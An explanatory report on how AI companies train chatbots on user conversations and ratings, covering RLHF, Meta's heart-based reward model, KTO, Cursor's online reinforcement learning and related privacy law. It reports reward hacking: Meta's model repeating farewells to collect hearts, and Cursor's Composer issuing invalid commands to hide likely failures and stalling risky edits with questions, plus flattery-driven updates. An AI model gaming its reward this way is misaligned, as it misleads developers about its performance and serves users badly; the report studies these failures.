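# Training AI models on user conversations and feedback: effects on safety, factuality and creativity, and the data-protection issues

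## How does a user's conversation become part of a model?

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Their developers train these models mostly on text from the public internet, material they license and work they pay people to write. They also train on user data, meaning what people type, upload or say to the chatbot, its replies, and the feedback people leave on those replies. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their responses. Most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default, as Barrett (2026) reported at the end of September in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*.

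### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training means adjusting the weights. In pre-training, the long first stage, the company runs huge amounts of text through the model and has it predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the word that came next in the text would get a slightly higher probability. Over many sentences, "right", "around" and "back" become the most probable words. The model does not keep a file of the sentences, although OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that on rare occasions a model repeats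 some of what it trained on.

After pre-training, a model continues text rather than answering requests. In an example selected to show this, researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more writing assignments. Post-training is everything done after pre-training to turn such a model into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. OpenAI (2025) places both ChatGPT conversations and user feedback at this stage in an outline of its own process.

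The classic method has three steps and comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good replies to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those replies by the same next-word method. It learns to imitate them.
2. **Training a reward model.** People rank several replies to the same prompt. A separate model then trains on the rankings until it can give any reply a single number that predicts how a person would rate it.
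3. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score is the reward signal, and the model in training goes by the name of "policy", since it amounts to a rule for choosing replies.

If the reward model gives the preferred reply a score of r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the probability it assigns to the human's choice is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead for the preferred reply gives about 88%. Training raises that probability across all the pairs people have judged. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

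During reinforcement learning, they also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved further from the model of step 1. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without this penalty, a policy trained to maximise its score can end up producing replies that score well but serve people badly. This step requires prompts but no human judgements.

### InstructGPT, an early case on the record

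OpenAI published far more detail about InstructGPT's training data than its help pages now give about ChatGPT's. Some prompts came from contractors, and the rest came from customers who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying the models OpenAI offers to software developers. Customers supplied 1,430 of the 12,725 training prompts for supervised fine-tuning (11%), 26,584 of the 33,207 for the reward model (80%), and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning.

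Customers mostly supplied questions. About 40 hired contractors wrote the example answers and did the rankings, and they had to infer what each customer wanted. The paper doesn't describe any use of customers' own ratings.

Ouyang and colleagues left out production traffic (conversations with deployed products) because informed consent was easier to get in OpenAI's Playground. Each time a user switched to an InstructGPT model there, an alert warned that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The team dropped near-duplicates, capped each customer at roughly 200 prompts and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training set. According to OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), human annotators removed this information, which means that people read the prompts before they were filtered.

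Contractors preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where a reply should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also less toxic when told to be respectful, though no less biased. It still answered some questions as if their false premises were true, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

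The paper cannot establish how much of this is due to users, because the team never ran the same recipe without customer prompts. The nearest comparison was between InstructGPT and versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the gap partly to content. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. That explanation is plausible, but the public collections also lacked the contractors' rankings, and the test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of customer data.

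### One chat, from log to release

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, her blood-pressure medicine. The chatbot replies that the two are fine together. She answers that her pharmacist warned her the combination can harm the kidneys, and she taps thumbs-down. What happens to the conversation next depends on the company. The rules below are those of OpenAI and of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as of August 2026 unless another date appears.

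**Logging (documented).** The company stores the conversation so that the user can reopen it later. Rating a response with a thumbs up or down may create another record. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as it stood in November 2025, the company stored the entire related conversation when a user gave such a rating.

**Eligibility (documented).** Software has to check whether the company's terms allow training on this chat. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on chats from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. Temporary Chats are excluded, as are business accounts by default. Even if the woman had opted out months ago, her thumbs-down would count as a choice to give feedback. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, including her prescription, even though she meant to rate only one wrong sentence.

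**Filtering (documented in outline).** OpenAI separates chats from user accounts and filters out identifying information before training. According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. In a chat about two drugs, the user's email address can be removed without making the chat less useful for training, but the drug names have to stay for the model to learn anything from it.

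**Sampling.** Neither company's main page on training says what share of eligible chats the company uses or how it selects them. A company might favour thumbs-down chats because they expose failures, or discard medical ones because they carry risk, but outsiders cannot tell whether either company does this.

**Human review (partly documented, partly leaked).** *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, from leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scale in its title. The contractors see anonymised chats, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). These reports don't give the odds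 that a reviewer would open the medicine chat.

**Conversion (undocumented).** A raw chat must first be turned into a training example. A contractor could write the correct reply as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. Engineers could pair the bad reply with a better one and use the pair to train a reward model. Or they could keep only her opening question and use it as a prompt for reinforcement learning. Someone should also check the pharmacist's warning, which is correct in this case, because users complain about correct answers too. OpenAI confirms that users contribute to its reinforcement learning from human feedback if their settings allow it, but does not explain how it turns their chats into examples.

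**Training and release (documented only as a fact).** OpenAI states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. The medicine chat would be one of a great many examples and would shift the model's weights very slightly. Its influence might not last. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so the chat would influence a later generation only if it were selected again. Neither company describes a way for the woman to find out whether her chat was used in training, or for which release.

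### Four uses, and memory

The phrase "training on chats" covers at least four things a company can do with the medicine chat, and they differ in which weights change.

A developer can train the chatbot directly on a user's chat about a medicine, using the chat as a demonstration or a prompt. It can also use the chat to train a reward model, which users never interact with and which scores the chatbot's replies during training. The chat then affects the chatbot only through those scores, but its influence can spread further because the reward model also scores replies about other medicines.

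Conversations can also be used to train safety classifiers, which sort text into categories, for instance to pick out requests that break a company's terms. Anthropic may train models for its Safeguards team on conversations flagged for safety review, and it lists flagging as an alternative to the user's permission. A flagged conversation can therefore help train a classifier even if the user has refused general training. A question about ibuprofen and blood pressure probably would not be flagged, but one about a fatal dose might be.

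Finally, the company can use the chat as a test. It puts the woman's question to a new version of the model and checks whether the reply now mentions the kidneys. Testing does not change the model's weights, but the result may determine whether the company releases the new version or trains it further. Test material has to stay out of the training set, or the model may score well only because it has seen the material before. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested InstructGPT on 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to its training. They describe filtering personal information only from the training prompts, which suggests why testing matters for privacy. Read literally, a promise not to train on a chat still allows a company to test on it, and evaluation is the purpose of Project Lily, according to Tech Times UK.

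Memory features do none of these things. When a chatbot "remembers" that a user takes lisinopril, its software has saved a note and adds it to the model's input in her later chats. The model's weights and other users' replies do not change, and the effect ends when the software stops adding the note. OpenAI puts the memory controls under Personalization and the training controls under Data controls, and switching off one does not switch off the other. Switching off training does not delete stored chats either, according to OpenAI's *Data controls FAQ* as of June 2026.

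### Why companies want the data, and why the law comes in

User data is cheap because users write their prompts and corrections for free, whereas OpenAI had to recruit, screen, instruct and pay the contractors behind InstructGPT. User data is also plentiful, and post-training does not need much. By OpenAI's figures, InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training, yet it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Most importantly, user data shows what people really ask. OpenAI says that "exposure to real-world problems and data" helps its models improve.

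Data from real use reflects only the people who happen to be using the model. Ouyang and colleagues noted that OpenAI had drawn its early customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. They also noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

Realistic chats are valuable for training, but they raise legal problems because they contain personal data. The medicine chat includes health information about a person whom someone might still recognise, and other chats describe relatives, patients or colleagues who never consented. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. For its training data, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. People must also be told what happens to their data. Constantin tied the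 Project Lily reports to a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, which placed the duty to inform people on the company that collects the data. Data is also hard to withdraw once it has been used for training. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, and Anthropic warns users that their rights to object and to request deletion are limited, and that acting on such requests in its training dataset is complex.

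## How is a tap of approval turned into a training signal?

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has explained how it turns a user rating into training data. The rating is the heart that people can leave on a reply from its Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, from the choice of the heart to a live test of the models it helped to train. The paper dates from July 2025 and covers the Llama 3 generation of models, which are now old, but it remains the fullest account from a deployed product.

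### Why Meta chose hearts

To leave a heart, a user presses and holds a reply and picks the emoji. That makes it explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate rating. Implicit feedback is whatever a company infers from behaviour, such as a rephrased question or an abandoned chat. (Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, though a long press is about as deliberate as a tap gets.)

Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. Hearts are more common in chats where people treat the AI as a companion, in recommendations and in help with personal writing. People often leave one to end a conversation warmly.

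Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to whether people keep using the product. To test that link, they compared the ratings people gave on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how many prompts and image requests they made that first day. When the share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

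This is fairly weak evidence that a model that collects more hearts would bring more users back. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, so the comparison mostly reflects a few enthusiasts. People who already like chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, in which case collecting more hearts would not bring anyone back. The live test could have shown whether it does, but Han and colleagues report only the test's effect on hearts.

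### From a million replies to one number

The training set held a million examples from real conversations, which the team analysed in de-identified form. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply and a label, which was 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if not. The team raised the share of hearts from one in a thousand replies to 10%, or 100,000 examples. Finding that many hearts takes about 100 million replies. Without this step, a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

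A label of 0 is only weak evidence that a reply was bad, because users leave 999 replies in a thousand without a heart, including many they found useful. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish replies that get a heart from the rest, which is different from distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

For the classifier, the team took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and replaced its last layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number, p. This is the estimated chance of a heart, and Han and colleagues call the resulting reward model P[Love]. Training lowers a quantity called binary cross-entropy:

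loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label. If a reply got a heart, an estimate of p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized much more heavily. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time.

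The number p is still not the real chance of a heart, because hearts were a hundred times more common in the training set than in life. The correction is easiest in odds. In training, the odds of a heart were 1 to 9, and in real traffic they are 1 to 999. Every estimate therefore has odds that are too high by a factor of 999/9, or 111. An output of 0.5 means even odds. Divided by 111, these become 1 to 111, a true chance of 1 in 112, or about 0.9%. An output of 0.9 corresponds to about 7.5%, and an output of 0.1 to the average of 0.1%. (All this assumes that the team picked its examples at random from the replies with hearts and from those without.)

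The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so it makes no difference when the reward model only has to pick the better one. It matters when somebody reads the score as a forecast or adds it to other scores. Han and colleagues report average scores between 0.022 and 0.029 for their finished models, more than twenty times the actual rate of heart reactions, which suggests that they did not correct the scores.

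### Training on three rewards

A chatbot trained on hearts alone would have no reason to be accurate or safe. Meta therefore used three reward models:

- **Helpfulness:** a 70-billion-weight model trained on paid annotators' choices between two replies.
- **Safety:** an 8-billion-weight model trained on expert judgements of harmful replies.
- **Love:** P[Love], trained on the hearts.

Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The policy, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, generated four replies to each prompt. The reward model for that prompt scored them, and the policy trained on the highest-scoring reply. As with InstructGPT, a penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. One such run took one to two days on 256 high-end chips.

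The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the love reward, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The engineers choose these weights, which are unrelated to the weights inside a model.

P[Love] sometimes gives low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request, even with good reason. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier. That barely helped, so they left the data as it was and relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores.

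### The live test

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
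| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These increases mean roughly 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial even though they had randomised users, and one user can leave dozens of hearts. The 28% increase would very likely remain statistically significant if the calculation accounted for this, but the 9.7% increase, with a p-value of 0.034, might not.

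Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero, and only the differences between them carry meaning. The formula given earlier for InstructGPT's reward model converts those differences into preference rates. If Meta's scores follow the same scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to one from the aggressive version about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. The loss is real, but smaller than "16%" suggests. The decline in safety is harder to dismiss. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, yet the violation rate rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

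Users mostly saw a change of tone. Replies grew more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The team also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and expected it to improve only tone and style.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people leave hearts as they sign off. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye and kept saying it turn after turn. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in a way its designers did not intend. Han and colleagues found it only in the aggressive version, but the moderate one seems to do it too. Its rate of "bye" nearly tripled,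 it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and in one of their own examples it answers a user's greeting with a farewell. They suggest that future work count the love reward only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that the model is rewarded for a goodbye only where one makes sense.

### How far can the reward model be trusted?

Before any of this training, the team had checked P[Love] against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They ran each version on the same 10,000 prompts and compared its average score with the change in hearts that Meta had measured when it tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. This figure is quite uncertain because it is based on only ten versions (a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.80 to 0.99), but even a correlation of 0.80 would make P[Love] a useful check before a release.

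But none of those ten versions had trained on hearts, so none had learned to exploit the score's errors. The three new versions allow a rough check of its forecasts. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both forecasts were too high, though within the confidence intervals. The "bye" problem shows a deeper limit, since P[Love] can correctly predict that people will send a heart to a farewell they had no use for.

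A later account is more pessimistic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of repeatedly improving conversational models in production, covers models that predict a thumbs-up or whether the user will continue the chat. Their scores tracked those of an ordinary preference reward model well. As direct targets for reinforcement learning, they failed for four reasons:

- **Timing.** Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
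- **Endings.** Users tend to give thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The result resembled the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.
- **Topics.** The balance of good and bad ratings differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can score well by recognising the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.
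- **Mood.** The reward model gives too much importance to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

The team kept these models only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. This resembles Meta's method, which also ranked replies and trained on the best. But on the prompts set aside for love, Meta chose the best reply by its P[Love] score, whereas in *CharacterFlywheel* the user signal is one of several scores.

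### Ratings without pairs

Training InstructGPT's reward model required at least two replies to the same prompt, because the formula uses the difference between their scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that adjusts the chatbot directly without a reward model, also needs pairs. Chatbot users normally see only one reply. The woman who gave the ibuprofen answer a thumbs-down never saw an alternative, so her rating contains no comparison. A company can't just pair her thumbs-down with another user's thumbs-up, because the two people asked different questions and ratings depend partly on the kind of request. A warm farewell, for example, tends to get more hearts than a correct tax calculation.

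P[Love] avoids the problem by predicting each rating separately. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences, kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it 1 or 0 according to whether annotators had preferred it. A classifier trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply from new pairs than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The test was easier than the real task, though, because every 0 marked a reply that somebody had compared with another and rejected, while a 0 in Meta's data usually means only that the user didn't react.

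Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does without both the pairs and the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs only single replies with a label of desirable or undesirable. It starts from how much training has changed the probability of a reply y to a prompt x:

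r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the probability under the policy and π_ref the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, so r is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The loss is the average, over all examples, of:

- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable reply
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable reply

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the S-shaped curve from InstructGPT's reward model. The reference point z₀ measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model in general. β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example counts.

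Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 0 and both λs are 1. The ibuprofen reply, which got a thumbs-down, starts at r = 0 with a loss of 0.5. If training lowers r to −10, the loss falls to 0.27. The reply is then about 22,000 times less likely, but in a reply of 200 tokens this requires each token to become only 5% less likely. At r = −50 the loss is below 0.01 and can barely fall further, so training effectively stops lowering r.

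The reference point z₀ is there to make the policy learn what is specific to the liked replies. If the policy instead raises their probability through a blunt change that affects all its output, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Because z₀ is slow to compute exactly, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt and averaging the changes in probability.

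Because the curve is flat at its ends, KTO also largely ignores a liked reply if the policy gives it an extremely low probability. This limits the harm from mistaken taps, but it also means KTO can fail to learn from replies that are unusual and good. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. They also point out that when users disagree about a reply, KTO with equal λs favours the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

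In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion weights. Switching from DPO to KTO raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO still did better than DPO when the team made the data lopsided by discarding 90% of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to compensate. Their rule of thumb is that λ_D times the number of desirable examples should be between 1 and 1.5 times the same product for undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D should be 10 to 15.

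Under this rule, if every reply without a heart counted as undesirable, λ_D would have to be 1,000 or more, far beyond the ratios in these experiments, and most of the "undesirable" replies would be perfectly good. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down much better, because both labels come from a user's decision. But the evidence for thumbs is still indirect, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their single ratings by splitting up existing preference data. They wrote that tests in real deployments were still needed.

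### The GPT-5 router

User feedback can also train a part of the product that doesn't write replies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trained the router on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

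If someone gets a quick answer and then switches to the reasoning model by hand, the router probably chose wrongly. Unlike switching and user preference, correctness does not depend on what users like, so the three signals can conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened a later model's default thinking time because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, users preferred faster responses. A router trained mainly on preference could likewise start choosing the fast model more often, even on questions where the reasoning model is more accurate. Whether that happened depends on how much weight correctness had in training, which is not clear from OpenAI's brief description.

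The router was the default only briefly. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free and cheapest plans, saying it wanted to maximise choice, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In June 2026 it let paying users turn automatic switching on or off. By late October 2026, most people chose a level of thinking themselves, and automatic extra thinking remained as a setting in ChatGPT Business, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

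### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers who use AI assistants give feedback at a much higher rate than people who chat. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. This is implicit feedback, because programmers press the key to get the code rather than to rate it. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

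*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor turns this into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The policy therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This scheme assigns a value to showing nothing, which a heart-based reward cannot do. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

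This method requires feedback on suggestions from the current version of the model, because an earlier version would have made different ones. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy each one and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the improvement came from showing programmers fewer bad suggestions.

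Developers have to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's method, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. The rule therefore also records a rejection when a phone call distracts the programmer for those 10 seconds.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Such follow-ups are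 also a source of training data.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, for instance when trying to read a file. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since discarded examples could not count against it. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the agent began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that edits were declining and changed the reward. At Meta, by contrast, the models trained on hearts asked fewer questions. How often a model asks questions thus depends heavily on how its training examples are selected and scored, which its users never see.

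Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will not put up with it. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The argument is reasonable for code that fails at once, but weaker for code that works today and contains a security hole, which a programmer may happily accept. The goodbyes that Meta's users rewarded also count against the argument.

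GitHub, the Microsoft-owned maker of the Copilot coding assistant, was more cautious with a similar feature in 2025. It first trained the model on editing sessions that staff volunteers recorded, then used reinforcement learning with another AI model as the judge. Finally, it tried promising versions on a small share of real requests and measured how often users accepted or hid the suggestions before deciding which to release. Nearly thirty candidates from that summer failed to replace the existing model.

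Users' acceptance of suggestions, previously used to test coding models, is now also used to train them. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), dated 25 March, announced that from 24 April the company would train on interactions from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. The data includes suggestions that users accept or modify, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As evidence that this works, GitHub cites an earlier trial with data from Microsoft employees, which raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it does not say by how much.

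## How can a model learn from what users write next?

Few people tap a heart or a thumb, but everyone who continues a chat writes another message, which often shows what they thought of the reply. The woman who asked about ibuprofen gave a thumbs-down, which marks the whole reply as bad. She also told the chatbot about her pharmacist's warning, which identifies the mistake and corrects it.

Most public research on such messages uses two collections. WildChat holds more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, some containing personal details that people typed in. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday needs. Visitors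 to the Arena were mostly testing the models, often with short or ill-defined tasks.

Estimates of how many follow-up messages contain feedback vary. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. More than a third of the messages after the first in each conversation were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, and under 2% were praise. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classed 17% of 10,000 follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. The estimates probably differ because Jin and colleagues also counted users who only added a detail to their request. Praise was rare in both studies, so these methods learn mainly from complaints.

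### Labels, rewrites and rules

The simplest approach is to infer a rating of each reply from the user's next message. Peng and colleagues had a language model label replies in WildChat from 1 to 4, according to whether the user rejected the reply (1), corrected an error (2), engaged with it, for instance by asking a related question (3), or expressed satisfaction (4). They discarded unclear cases, which left about 186,000 examples. Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probabilities that a reply's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them to 1 to get a score. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Like Meta's P[Love], WildReward is trained on single replies rather than pairs.

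On a test where the worse reply often has the more attractive style, the larger WildReward model picked the better reply 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another standard test, it did worse than seven of the eight. Taking the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

A small share of bad labels can make a model much less safe. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which a user complained about a justified refusal. Before the labels for these cases were corrected, the smaller WildReward model ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% afterwards. But the correction also reduced how often the model ranked a helpful answer to a harmless question above a refusal, from 97% to 72%.

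A label also discards the content of the complaint. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept that content by building preference pairs. GPT-4 searched 148,715 WildChat conversations for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as gratitude, a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error. It then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply to fit, under an added instruction to keep the reply safe. In the ibuprofen chat, the new reply would mention the kidneys. Pairing each new reply with the one that drew the complaint produced 20,281 pairs for DPO.

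Training on them helped, but only part of the gain came from the user data. Shi and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model, and they adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The win rate of Phi 3, a small model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But GPT-4 had written the preferred replies, and a small model can learn from GPT-4's writing without any user data. When the team trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's replies to prompts from an ordinary instruction collection, it reached 32.5%, so the user data added about 2 of the 10.6 points. It also added 2 points for LLaMA 3, but for Qwen 2 it did slightly worse than the ordinary prompts. In a second version, where each small model wrote both replies itself, user data beat the ordinary prompts by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

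Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Meta. They had the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 rewrite replies that users had complained about, and trained it to prefer the rewrites. The model also received a "persona", a summary of each user's tastes drawn from their past chats. In a control experiment, the model wrote new replies without seeing the old reply or the complaint.

An AI judge, imitating individual WildChat users, compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time, the control 46.3% and the model trained on complaints 52.0%. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't judge answers from a particular user's point of view, the three models scored 20.9%, 34.7% and 35.2%. The content of complaints helped the model suit the person complaining but barely improved its answers in general. Nearly all of the benefit depended on using a reward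 model to filter out poor prompts and poor rewrites; without it, the gain on the user-based test shrank to 2.5 points.

Many requests get no follow-up. For each of these, the team had the model write 64 replies, and a reward model that took the persona into account picked the best and worst as a pair. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 77.9%, but a reward model without personas reached 77.0%. Jin and colleagues also report that rewriting raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users in that experiment complained only about steps that human experts had already marked as wrong, so it measures the value of complaints that are always justified.

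In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) first convert feedback into rules. For example, if a user complains that a news article about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores the paper's social impact, the model extracts two rules, to write in an accessible style and to stress real-world impact. It then revises the article to follow these rules, and the original and revised versions again form a pair.

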